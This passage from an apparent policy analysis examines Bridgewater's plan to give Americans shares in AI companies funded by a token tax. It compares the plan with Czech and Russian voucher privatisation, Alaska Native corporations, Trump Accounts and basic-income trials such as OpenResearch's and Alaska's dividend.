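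Even a temporary crash could hurt people. The Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to return to its peak. Someone who received shares at the peak and needed the money within ten years would have lost a great deal.

Buying shares over time reduces the danger of overpaying, because spending the same amount each year buys more shares when prices are low. A token tax would interfere with this because it raises more when AI is booming, which is also when AI shares are likely to be expensive. Suppose shares cost $150 in a boom year and $60 in a slump the next year, and the tax raises $200 billion in the first year and $100 billion in the second. Spending the money as it arrives would buy 3 billion shares, while spending $150 billion each year would buy 3.5 billion. The government could get closer to the higher number by saving some of the revenue from boom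 years to spend in slumps.

With a stock tax, the public can't overpay, but the public's income from the shares would still rise and fall with the market. If the shares in Sanders's fund lost a quarter of their value, as chip makers' shares did, a $1,000 annual payment would become $750.

A good reason to accept some of this risk is that owning the shares could partly protect citizens against lower wages. If AI replaces many workers, the companies supplying it may become much more valuable. If AI disappoints, the shares will do badly but more people will keep their jobs. The protection could fail in a recession, when share prices fall and companies often use new technology to cut staff.

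Bridgewater's proposal could also fail if the government bought shares in the wrong companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz calculate that a 2% stock tax on every company listed on American exchanges would create a $1 trillion fund. They suggest it to pay for reparations, but the same method could give citizens a larger fund than Bridgewater's $600 billion without anyone guessing which companies will profit from AI.

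## What happened when governments gave citizens shares

Most people accept free or very cheap shares when a government offers them. Their gains depend on whether they can sell, who manages the shares and whether the companies do well. In the 1990s, many Russians sold their claims to shares for cash, and most Czechs handed theirs to investment funds. Alaska Natives couldn't sell their shares even when the companies were losing money. Bridgewater's plan would need rules for each of these problems.

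### How vouchers became shares

When communist rule ended, the Czech and Russian governments owned nearly all large companies, and few citizens had enough savings to buy them. Both governments issued vouchers that people could exchange for shares.

Any resident Czech citizen over 18 could buy a booklet of 1,000 voucher points for 1,030 crowns, or about $35, according to *Mass Privatization, Distributive Politics, and Popular Support for Reform* (Earle, Gehlbach and colleagues, 1997). Officials set a price in points for each company's shares, and people used their points to bid. If bids far exceeded the shares available, officials sold none and raised the price for the next round. If there were few bids, officials lowered the price. The first sale, in 1992, took five rounds, and a second began in 1994.

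The companies on offer were valued at about 350 billion crowns in total, according to *Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation* (Šuterová, 2020). About six million people took part in each sale, so that was roughly 58,000 crowns per person, for two booklets that cost 2,060 crowns. But the valuation came largely from company accounts, which were a poor guide to what buyers would pay for communist-era factories.

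About 85% of eligible Czechs took part in each sale, partly because investment funds advertised. Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no connection with Harvard University, promised people ten times the price of their booklet after a year if they entrusted their points to its funds. Handing points to a fund was also much easier than choosing among the 1,491 companies in the first sale.

Russia gave its vouchers to almost everyone, including children. Some 144 million people received one, with a face value of about $25, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. They had until July 1994 to use it to buy shares in their own employer, bid for shares at a public auction or invest in a fund. Russians could also sell the voucher itself for cash, whereas Czechs could sell only after their points had become shares.

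### Selling early

About 30% of Russians sold their vouchers for cash because they had no faith in the scheme, while an estimated 46% invested them, according to The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization*. Those percentages imply that around 43 million people sold and 66 million invested. *Privatizing Russia*, by Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who took part in the reform, reports that 40 million Russians owned shares when the programme ended in July 1994. This is fewer than 66 million, perhaps because parents invested their children's vouchers in their own names.

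Selling vouchers was often reasonable. Russian consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, so many families needed cash, and nobody knew what a voucher was worth. All 144 million vouchers had a total face value of only $3.6 billion, although two-thirds of Russian industry was privately owned by the end of the programme. People who knew which factories were valuable, including the managers who ran them, gained the most from this confusion.

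Americans who received shares in a listed AI company would be much better informed than Russians who received vouchers. They could look up the share price at any time and sell for close to that price. Shares in an unlisted lab, which have no market price, would be more like the Russian vouchers.

The need for cash would be similar, though. If the government handed out $600 billion of AI shares and recipients sold 30% of them, sales would total $180 billion, or about 1.3% of the value of the companies covered by Sanders's bill. Assuming that sales lower share prices by as much as purchases raise them, the two estimates of the effect of purchases imply a fall of between 1% and 6% if everyone sold at once. Handing out the shares gradually would reduce that fall.

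A clear market price doesn't prevent losses. In 1979, the Canadian province of British Columbia gave five shares in a resources company to each eligible resident who applied, and offered more for sale at 6 Canadian dollars each. The price rose at first but collapsed during the 1980s. People who sold early did better than those who kept their shares, and those who had bought extra shares lost savings.

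### Who ended up controlling the companies

Czech investment funds collected 72% of the points in the first sale and 63.5% in the second, according to Šuterová. The ten largest funds held 56% of the funds' points in the first sale, or about 40% of all points. State-owned banks owned many of the funds, so the new private companies might not be fully private, according to Transitions Online.

Fund managers had little reason to improve the companies their funds owned shares in. All the funds under one manager could together hold at most 20% of any company, and the manager could charge investors at most 2% of a fund's value each year. Suppose a manager's work made a company worth 100 million crowns more. A fund with 20% of the shares would gain 20 million crowns, and the manager's fee would rise by 400,000 crowns a year. If the manager instead persuaded the company to sell property to a friend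 for 20 million crowns less than it was worth, the manager and the friend could share the 20 million.

Czechs called this kind of theft "tunnelling", as if someone had removed a company's assets through a tunnel. It damaged the reputation of voucher privatisation, but Šuterová argues that it was the exception. She compared the share prices of 149 funds with the whole Prague stock market between 1993 and 1999 and found that most performed about as well as the market.

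That result offers limited reassurance, because the market index consisted of the same companies that the funds owned. If insiders were stealing from many of those companies, the index would have fallen along with the funds, and the comparison would not have revealed the theft. The sample also left out funds that never traded publicly, and authorities eventually found fraud at 27 of the 149 funds it included, or 18%. Most funds became less volatile and more valuable relative to the market around 1998, when the government tightened the law, which suggests that better regulation helped.

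In Russia, managers and workers took control of most companies. They could buy shares cheaply in closed auctions, while investment funds had to pay much higher prices in open ones. The funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers but ended up with only 5.7% of the ownership of the privatised companies, according to *Voucher Privatization Funds*. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 funds with shares in about 5,000 companies for *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* and concluded that the funds had little influence over how insiders ran the companies.

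Many Russians blame the vouchers for the rise of the oligarchs, a small group of politically connected billionaires. The vouchers did contribute to the concentration of wealth, because they put much of industry into private hands without creating owners strong enough to resist insiders. But several oligarchs acquired their most valuable oil and metals companies through a separate scheme in 1995, when banks lent the government money and received shares as security. The government didn't repay the loans, and the banks sold the shares cheaply to companies linked to themselves.

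### What economists concluded

Early verdicts were favourable. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in a paper also called *Privatizing Russia*, judged privatisation the country's most successful reform. By September 1993, privatised companies employed more than 20% of industrial workers. This was evidence that privatisation was moving quickly, which mattered to reformers who feared that a later government would reverse their work. It gave little indication of whether the companies would become more productive or whether small shareholders would ever receive a dividend.

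Later research paid more attention to who the new owners were. *Origin and concentration* (Hanousek, Kočenda and Svejnar, 2006), a study of a large number of Czech firms, found that performance improved under foreign owners with large stakes, but not generally under domestic private owners. Spreading ownership widely was therefore a poor way to improve management.

This matters less for Bridgewater's plan, which isn't meant to improve how AI companies are run. If citizens owned about 4% of the industry, the current founders and investors would stay in charge. The Czech experience is more relevant to choosing who would manage the citizens' shares. American law makes tunnelling from a mutual fund difficult, since a separate institution usually holds the assets and the fund must publish its value every trading day. Those protections are much weaker for private funds that buy unlisted shares.

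### Whether shares made people support the reforms

Jensen prefers shares to cash partly because he thinks they let people participate more fully in the economy. President Trump expects people to like AI better if they own part of it. The Czech government had similar hopes for its vouchers, and Earle and colleagues tested those hopes in a January 1996 survey of 1,459 people.

People who took part in the voucher programme were more supportive of economic reform than those who did not, even after adjusting for income, education and age. But most of the difference came from participants who still had their shares. Those who had sold soon after receiving them were less supportive. If holding shares changes people's minds, a handout they can sell immediately will win over fewer of them.

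The survey can't establish that, because people who already believed in markets may have been more willing to keep their shares. In a separate programme, the Czech government returned farms, buildings and businesses that the communists had confiscated. This gives slightly better evidence, because the recipients hadn't chosen whether their families would lose property decades earlier. Among respondents, 18% had received something, and Earle and colleagues estimated that this raised the share of people satisfied with economic reform by about a quarter. However, families with property may have favoured markets all along.

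A family farm is also worth far more than a $35 booklet. Bridgewater's plan would give each American at most about $1,750 in shares, spread over several years. That may be too little to change how someone feels about a technology that threatens their job.

### Shares that Alaska Natives could not sell

In 1971, Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by transferring about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new corporations that they would own. Natives alive on the day the law passed usually received 100 shares in one of twelve regional corporations, and many also received shares in a village corporation. (Alaska's better-known oil dividend is a separate programme that pays cash to all residents.)

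Congress banned sales of the shares for 20 years. In 1987, before the ban ended, it extended the ban indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders voted to remove it. No regional corporation's shareholders have done so. Holders can leave shares to their heirs or give them to close relatives, but they can't sell them to an oil company or an investment fund.

The ban kept the land and the corporations in Native hands, which was its main purpose. It also meant that holders could not sell their shares when the businesses did badly. The economist Steve Colt calculated that between 1973 and 1993 the regional corporations lost about $380 million in their direct business operations, roughly 80% of the cash they had started with. One of them, the Bering Straits Native Corporation, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1986. Because the shares had no market, holders could not learn of trouble from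 a falling price, and managers did not face the embarrassment of one.

Results later improved, but they differed greatly between regions. A holder of 100 shares in the Arctic Slope corporation, which has oil on its land, has received thousands of dollars in a good year, while holders elsewhere have sometimes received nothing. Congress had anticipated part of this problem and required each regional corporation to share 70% of its income from timber and minerals with the others, which gave every holder some protection if their own corporation earned little.

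The law gave no shares to children born after 1971, who had to wait to inherit them. Several corporations have since voted to issue shares to younger people. This reduces what existing holders receive, since doubling the number of shares halves the dividend on each one. Some corporations limited the effect by issuing shares that expire when the holder dies.

Alaska's experience is weak evidence of how Americans in general would manage AI shares, because the Native corporations were new, owned land with cultural importance and had to serve their communities as well as make money. But a ban on selling AI shares would have the same basic effect on any holder, who could not sell out of a failing company or raise cash from the shares in an emergency.

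### Accounts locked until adulthood

The United States already has a programme that gives people an investment instead of cash. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into a "Trump Account" for each child born between 2025 and 2028. The child must be a US citizen, but family income doesn't matter (Fortune, 2025). Private donors can add money. Ray Dalio, Bridgewater's founder, and his wife Barbara pledged $75 million, or $250 for each of about 300,000 children.

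The money must go into low-cost funds that track a broad index of American shares, and nobody can normally withdraw it before the year the child turns 18. If the shares earned 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 in today's money by then. After that, most retirement account rules apply. Withdrawals of the government's deposit and its growth count as taxable income, with a 10% penalty before age 59½ unless the money pays for something the law permits, such as college or a first home.

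The oldest children in the scheme won't turn 18 until 2043, so there is no evidence yet on whether they will keep their investments. Parents also have to sign up, and Britain's experience suggests that many may not. Its Child Trust Funds gave a deposit to children born between September 2002 and early January 2011, and the tax authority had to open more than a quarter of the accounts because parents hadn't. In 2024, about 670,000 people aged 18 to 22 still hadn't claimed their money, worth an average of around £2,200 each.

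Trump Accounts are a good practical model for Bridgewater's plan because they use American tax law and listed shares. Congress could deposit AI shares in similar accounts for adults, but it would have to change the investment rules, since the present law excludes funds that track a single industry.

### The rules Bridgewater would need

The table compares the main rules in these programmes with what Bridgewater's public summaries and the trade press contain.

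| Programme | Who qualified | When holders could sell | What they owned | People born later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech vouchers | Resident citizens over 18 | After points became shares | Single companies or funds | Excluded after the second sale |
| Russian vouchers | Almost everyone | Immediately | Single companies or funds | Excluded |
| Alaska Native corporations | Alaska Natives alive in December 1971 | Never, unless shareholders vote to allow it | One regional corporation, often a village one too | Inheritance, or new shares if holders agree |
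| Trump Accounts | Citizens born 2025–2028 | From the year they turn 18 | Broad index funds | No $1,000 deposit after 2028 |
| Bridgewater's plan | "Citizens" | Not specified | Shares in leading AI companies | Not specified |

Hedgeweek reported that citizens would receive "direct equity", which suggests that they would own the shares themselves rather than have a claim on a public fund. Bridgewater has outlined how the shares would be owned, but its only stated condition for eligibility is citizenship. Neither Hedgeweek nor Bridgewater's own summary of its paper gives rules on resale or tax.

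A long ban on selling would conflict with Jensen's aim of giving politicians less control over when people benefit. Free resale fits his argument better, but it would turn the shares into a cash payment for anyone who sold on the first day. A compromise would be to lift the ban on selling for a fifth of the shares each year for five years. People could then meet an urgent need without selling everything, and would have time to learn what they owned.

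Tax could force some people to sell. If Congress treated $1,750 of shares as ordinary income, someone in the 22% tax bracket would owe $385 in cash. Congress could instead tax people only when they sold, but it would need to specify whether they owed tax on the full sale price or only on the gain since they received the shares. Poor recipients could lose even more in benefits. Supplemental Security Income, which supports disabled and older people with little money, generally limits a single person to $2,000 in countable assets. Congress exempted Alaska Native shares from such limits and could do the same for these shares.

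A fund would suit most recipients better than shares in individual companies. Someone with $1,750 spread over 20 companies would own less than $90 of each, and would have little reason to study their accounts or vote. A fund that tracked an index of AI companies would be cheap to run and give its manager little discretion over investments. But the manager would have the kind of concentrated influence that the Czech funds had, unless the law let citizens vote the shares.

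What each person received would depend most on who was eligible. Under the lower reading of Bridgewater's estimate, a third of the token tax would give the government about $50 billion a year to spend on shares, assuming AI use didn't fall. That would buy about $150 of shares a year for each of 340 million people. If the government gave the shares only to newborns, as with Trump Accounts, each of about 3.6 million babies a year would get nearly $14,000 worth, but today's workers, whose jobs AI might threaten, would get none.

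Limiting the handout to citizens would exclude more than 20 million immigrants, many of whom pay US taxes and would also pay more for AI. People who were born or became citizens after the last handout would also miss out, unless the government kept some shares in reserve for them. If it held back a tenth of a $600 billion purchase, everyone in the first handout would get about $1,590 instead of $1,750. About 4.4 million people are born or become citizens each year, so the reserve could give them the same amount for eight to nine years, provided the shares held their value.

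## Shares compared with a basic income

The shares in Bridgewater's proposal would pay far too little to replace a basic income. If the token tax raised $600 billion in total and the government spent it all on shares, each person would own about $1,750 worth and could draw about $70 a year. A universal basic income (UBI) of $1,000 a month would pay every adult $12,000 a year, but it would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, far more than a token tax could plausibly raise. Shares have one advantage over cash, because politicians would find it hard to take them back.

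### Jensen's argument

According to Hedgeweek, Jensen argues that shares would let people participate more fully in the economy than government cash payments would, and would give politicians less say over how and when people benefit.

The participation argument is strongest if AI does better than anyone expects. If AI companies' profits grew tenfold, shareholders would become richer without any new law, while a UBI of $12,000 would stay at $12,000 until Congress raised it. Congress could link the payment to GDP or to AI companies' profits, but a later Congress could remove the link.

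In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels make a similar case for giving everyone an ownership stake in AI. In the industrial era, most people shared in prosperity through their wages. If wages fall as a share of economic output, Berggruen and Gardels want people to earn more from capital. Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* (2026) describes the aim as building wealth "from below" as well as reducing its concentration at the top.

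### What each person would receive

The United States had about 342 million residents in mid-2025, roughly 268 million of them adults. The $70 a year comes from a rule of thumb for retirement savings. Under this rule, someone with a mix of shares and bonds can withdraw about 4% of their savings in the first year, and the same amount adjusted for inflation every year after that, with little risk of running out within 30 years. AI shares are riskier than such a mix, so 4% may be too much.

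Paid out as cash, $600 billion would cover a UBI of $1,000 a month for a little over two months. A 35% tax could fund the UBI permanently only if customers spent about $9.1 trillion a year on AI, or about 30% of US GDP in 2025. The UBI's annual cost of $3.2 trillion overstates the burden on taxpayers, though, because many people would pay for their own UBI through higher taxes. Someone who receives $12,000 a year and pays $12,000 more in tax is no better or worse off.

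Shares would look better if the government bought more of them every year. Suppose each person receives *C* dollars' worth a year, reinvests the dividends and sells nothing. If the shares return *r* a year after inflation, then after *n* years they are worth:

Value = *C* × ((1 + *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) ÷ *r*

The table applies this to the two readings of Bridgewater's estimate. If $600 billion is a four-year total, the government could spend about $440 per person each year. If it is a yearly sum, the government could spend about $1,750. The figures assume that all the revenue is spent on shares and stays level throughout. The amounts in brackets are the yearly income from a 4% withdrawal, in today's money.

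| Shares received | No return | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $440 a year for 10 years | $4,400 ($180) | $5,500 ($220) | $7,000 ($280) |
| $440 a year for 20 years | $8,800 ($350) | $14,500 ($580) | $25,200 ($1,010) |
| $1,750 a year for 10 years | $17,500 ($700) | $22,000 ($880) | $27,900 ($1,120) |
| $1,750 a year for 20 years | $35,000 ($1,400) | $57,900 ($2,310) | $100,200 ($4,010) |

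The best result in the table is a third of the $12,000 UBI. It requires 20 years of 10% returns, but American shares have historically earned about 7% after inflation. If the government split the revenue equally among shares, payroll tax cuts and displaced workers, every figure would fall by two-thirds.

A fairer comparison is between shares and a cash payment that costs the same, with the government paying out the $440 or $1,750 each year. With a 5% return, it would take about 17 years for a 4% withdrawal from the shares to exceed the yearly cash payment. With no return, it would take 25 years. After that, the shareholder would have the higher income and would keep it even if the tax ended. Shares are therefore a better deal for a 20-year-old with a steady job than for a 55-year-old who has just lost one.

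Giving people enough shares to replace a basic income is not feasible. A person would need $300,000 in shares to draw $12,000 a year at 4%. Giving that much to every adult would cost about $80 trillion, more than the value of all the companies listed on American stock exchanges at the end of 2025.

### What $1,000 a month did in Texas and Illinois

The best American evidence on a cash payment of this size comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) compared 1,000 people randomly assigned to receive $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 assigned to receive $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 when they joined, and their household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

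Economists expect a UBI to affect work differently from most benefits. A benefit that shrinks as people earn more discourages work in two ways: it makes people richer, and it reduces how much they gain from working an extra hour. A UBI doesn't shrink, so it discourages work only by making people richer.

The trial found this first effect to be moderate. In the September 2025 revision of the paper, recipients' labour market participation was 3.9 percentage points lower than the control group's, and they worked one to two hours a week less. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar a household received, its other income was about 29 cents lower. Recipients' households therefore received an extra $11,400 a year but ended up only about $8,100 a year better off than the control group.

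Most recipients did not stop working. The trial began during the pandemic, when many people had no job. Employment then rose from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the control group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, which puts the difference between the groups in the last two years at about 2 points.

Recipients used most of the time they gained for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no meaningful increase in childcare, job hunting or self-improvement. The money also didn't help people find better jobs. Recipients who were out of work stayed out 0.8 months longer on average than the control group, which averaged 7.8 months, and the researchers could rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but few more of them started one. Some younger recipients may have got more education.

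These findings weaken the claim that cash frees people to do more productive things. But recipients came to see work as more important, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on attitudes, and OpenResearch concludes that the cash let them choose work that suited their goals and families. A small fall in working hours would also matter less in the future that worries Bridgewater, where AI has made much of that work unnecessary.

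Shares worth as much would probably reduce work too, because the effect comes from being richer. Studies of lottery winners, who receive wealth rather than a wage supplement, have found both smaller and larger reductions than this trial did. Bridgewater's shares would have little effect on work mainly because $70 a year is so little.

### Spending and health

Recipients spent more on almost everything, especially everyday goods and services. Vivalt and colleagues found that people saved little of the money each month and used the rest to buy more or work less. Given shares instead, many people with similar incomes would probably sell them immediately if they could. Shares they couldn't sell would not help with the needs these families spent their cash on.

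The payments significantly reduced stress, mental distress and food insecurity in the first year, but the improvement faded in the second and third, according to the trial report quoted by Futurism. They had few significant effects on health overall. OpenResearch acknowledged in its summary that $1,000 a month "could only do so much", because cash alone cannot cure a chronic illness, create a childcare place or bring down rents.

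The fading of the early relief counts against the expectation that a UBI would make people permanently happier. But people may have got used to the higher income, as they do after a pay rise, and few would call pay rises worthless for that reason. For someone who has just lost a job, the early relief may matter more than whether it lasts.

### How far the trial applies to a national UBI

Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research, rates the trial's design "high". More than 95% of participants answered the main surveys, an unusually high rate. But the results are hard to apply to a permanent, national programme.

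Someone who knows the payments will stop after three years has a good reason to keep a job, so a permanent UBI could reduce work more. It could also give people enough security to retrain or move, which three years of payments may not. The trial involved too few people to affect prices or wages in their towns, and nobody's taxes rose to pay for it. Its participants were young adults on low incomes, so its results are little guide to how a laid-off accountant of 50 would respond. University of Chicago Urban Labs adds that the early findings leave out benefits to other members of the household, including children.

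Other trials do little to fill these gaps. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 such programmes in the United States between 2017 and 2025 in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank. Thirty assigned people at random and published results on employment. On average, these found that cash raised employment by 0.8 percentage points. But half of them gave money to 151 people or fewer, and on average 37% of participants dropped out. The results would be misleading if people whose lives were going badly were more likely to stop answering surveys in one group than in the other.

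In the four largest trials, employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Corinth and Mayhew calculate that a 10% rise in income reduced employment by about 1.8%, which is consistent with earlier research. But they advise against using any of these trials to predict the effects of a permanent national scheme.

### Alaska's dividend and employment

Alaska has paid a dividend to almost all its residents every year since 1982. The money comes from the earnings of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income in shares, bonds and property around the world. In 2025 the fund held more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident, about 60 times the $1,750 in Bridgewater's plan. Yet the yearly dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000.

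The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied how Alaska's dividend affected work. They compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states, choosing the weights to match Alaska's labour market before 1982 closely. If employment in Alaska had then fallen behind this average, the dividend would have been a likely cause. They found no effect on overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

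Jones and Marinescu suggest that some Alaskans worked less, while shops and restaurants hired more because residents had more to spend. A trial with 1,000 recipients scattered across two states could not detect this extra hiring. However, the Alaskan payment is much smaller than $12,000 a year, and oil money funds it. A UBI funded by higher taxes would leave some people with more to spend and others with less, so it would create fewer new jobs in shops and restaurants.

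If the token tax raised $600 billion a year and the government paid it all out in cash, each person would get $1,750 a year, close to a normal Alaskan dividend. Alaska's record suggests that a payment of that size would not noticeably reduce employment.

### How politicians cut the dividend

For more than three decades, Alaska set the dividend with a formula based on the fund's average earnings over five years. Oil prices collapsed after 2014 and left the state with a large deficit. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so its politicians had to introduce one, cut services, use savings or reduce the dividend.

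| Year | Dividend | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | The state paid the full amount under the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money |
| 2019 | $1,606 | Legislators rejected Governor Mike Dunleavy's call for about $3,000 |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Oil prices were high, and the state added a one-off energy payment |
| 2025 | $1,000 | The formula would have given roughly $3,800 |

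A state senator and two former legislators sued over the 2016 veto. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the dividend depends on a yearly decision by the legislature, which the governor can veto like any other spending. The formula is still in state law, but legislators don't have to follow it. Since 2018, they have also used the fund's earnings to pay for public services, so a larger dividend leaves less money for schools and roads.

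The dividend's popularity didn't prevent cuts. Dunleavy won the 2018 election after promising to restore the full amount, but legislators refused to pay it. The cuts hurt poor people most, because $1,000 is 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income.

Alaska's experience is good evidence for Jensen's view of politicians. The fund had plenty of money, the law contained a formula for the dividend, and voters wanted it, but legislators and two governors still set the payment according to the state's budget. The fund itself has been much safer than the dividend because the state constitution forbids spending its principal. A constitutional rule can therefore protect public investments from politicians, but this one also prevents the principal from being paid out to Alaskans.

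### Would politicians leave shares alone?

Politicians would find it much harder to take shares from people who already own them than to cut a basic income. If Alaska had put investments in residents' own names, Walker could not have vetoed the income from them. The owners would also have a constitutional right to compensation if the government took their shares, whereas nobody has a similar claim to next year's UBI.

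But Bridgewater's plan would take years to carry out, and Congress could stop buying shares at any time. If the government promised everyone $440 of shares a year for ten years and a new Congress cancelled the programme after three, people would keep $1,320 of shares but never receive the other $3,080. To reduce its deficit, Britain similarly stopped paying into Child Trust Fund accounts for new babies in 2011, but children who already had accounts kept them.

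Cash that people have already received is as safe from politicians as shares they already own. But a share can keep producing income after the programme ends, while a UBI recipient who has spent the money has nothing left from it. Jensen's argument therefore applies to the income from shares already handed out, which for the first decade or more would be a small part of what people were counting on.

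Politicians could also reduce the value of shares without taking them, by taxing sales more heavily, delaying the date when people may sell, or regulating AI companies in ways that lower their profits. Argentina's government went further in 2008, when it took over about $30 billion of private pension savings in accounts that belonged to individual workers. American courts would make that very difficult, but the case shows that the security of individual ownership depends on legal protection.

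Some cash programmes are harder to cut than Alaska's dividend. Congress has very rarely reduced Social Security payments to people already receiving them. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and many believe they have earned their benefits through payroll tax. A UBI might gain the same protection after several decades, but it would not start with it.

### Altman's move towards ownership

Sam Altman was once one of the best-known supporters of UBI. In 2016, according to CBS News, he wrote that technology might eliminate so many traditional jobs that a UBI would become necessary. He then helped pay for the OpenResearch trial. Altman now says that "cash payments will not be enough" and that he wants "universal basic wealth, better than universal basic income", as Saunders quotes him in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*. OpenAI's plan for a national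 fund follows the same idea.

The change was gradual. Altman had already proposed an "American Equity Fund" in a 2021 essay, to which large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. In July 2025, a year after the trial's first results, he was still "kind of excited" about UBI, according to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*. There is therefore little reason to think the results put him off.

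Altman has also suggested "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed payment, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). A small business owner might find this very useful, but someone who needs to pay the rent would have to sell the computing capacity, and its price could fall quickly as chips improve.

Altman's views matter because he runs one of the companies whose shares the public would own, but this also means he isn't neutral. A one-off gift of shares could cost OpenAI's investors much less than a permanent tax large enough to fund a UBI.

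### The defenders of cash

Unlike some AI executives, Dario Amodei still thinks a UBI could become necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Hogg (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* that he would fund it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax. "Broadly speaking, fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity," Amodei wrote. In that case the $3.2 trillion would be easier to afford, because the economy would be much larger by the time the country needed a UBI. The argument fails if the growth is slow to arrive or if the government can't tax it.

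The basic income campaigner Scott Santens distrusts politicians as much as Jensen does, but wants to pay people in cash. In *A tax system built on labor*, he objects to public funds that keep their shares, because one government could build a fund to do good and the next could use it to "reward friends and punish enemies". He proposes that every large company issue new shares worth 1.5% of its value each year. A public fund would sell them gradually over the following year and give everyone the cash. Santens argues that this dividend belongs to the public and is neither charity nor radical.

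Santens's objection doesn't apply to shares that citizens hold themselves, which is what Bridgewater proposes. He expects his 1.5% tax to raise $1.76 trillion a year and pay every American about $365 a month, but dividing that sum among 342 million people gives $429 a month. The total also looks too high. The tax would raise that much only if the companies were worth $117 trillion, and those listed on American exchanges were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025. Taxing listed companies alone would provide about $256 a month per person. That is still far more than Bridgewater's shares would pay, because Santens's tax would cover the whole economy and people would receive all the proceeds at once. But Congress could lower the rate in a difficult year, just as Alaska's politicians cut the dividend.

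Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* argues that a UBI would also support consumer spending if wages shrank. Cash would do this much better than shares, because recipients in the OpenResearch trial saved little of their cash, and people would have to sell their shares before they could spend the proceeds.

### Shares as protection against lower wages

The best economic argument for shares is that they could hedge against lower wages by gaining value when wages fall. A basic income of a fixed amount wouldn't increase to offset the loss.

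Bridgewater's proposed handout would be far too small to replace lost wages. Suppose a worker earning $60,000 has to take a job that pays $40,000, and the worker's $1,750 in AI shares rises tenfold in value. The gain is $15,750, less than one year's lost pay. To replace $20,000 a year by withdrawing 4% of the shares' value annually, the worker would need $500,000 in shares after the rise, or $50,000 before it, which is almost 30 times what the plan would provide.

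The hedge also depends on when the government buys the shares, because share prices already reflect what investors expect. If investors expect AI to replace millions of workers, the government will pay a high price, and the shares will rise sharply only if AI companies earn even more than investors expected. Workers could then lose their jobs, as investors had predicted, while their shares earned only an ordinary return. The hedge works best if the government buys before investors expect mass displacement.

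This kind of hedge protects workers as a group better than it protects any one of them. A translator could lose all her work to AI in a year when AI shares fall because of high interest rates or competition between labs. Her neighbour, a plumber with plenty of customers, would own the same shares as she does, whereas insurance would send the money to her.

### Help for people who lose their jobs

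Payments would be much larger if they went only to displaced workers. About 163 million Americans have jobs, and in the scenarios from Dynan and colleagues, AI reduces the number of workers by 2% or 6%. If the token tax raised $150 billion a year, the government could pay each displaced worker about $46,000 a year in the milder scenario or $15,000 in the more severe one. Everyone would get $440 a year if the same money were divided among the whole population.

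Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, proposed an "AI dividend" in April 2026. It would pay cash only if AI displaced a meaningful number of workers, and a token tax would provide part of the money, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). His campaign called it "an insurance policy". The plan would also give the public a stake in leading AI companies, so it uses both of Bridgewater's main tools, but it would pay the money out as cash. Hogg reports that Amodei supports wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs.

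Targeted help would require officials to decide who had lost work because of AI, and people would have less reason to look for a job if finding one ended their payments. It could also miss young people who can't find a first job, because they have no lost wage to insure. Each month, a 22-year-old in that position would get about $6 from Bridgewater's shares, while a UBI would pay them $1,000 without anyone having to establish why they were out of work.
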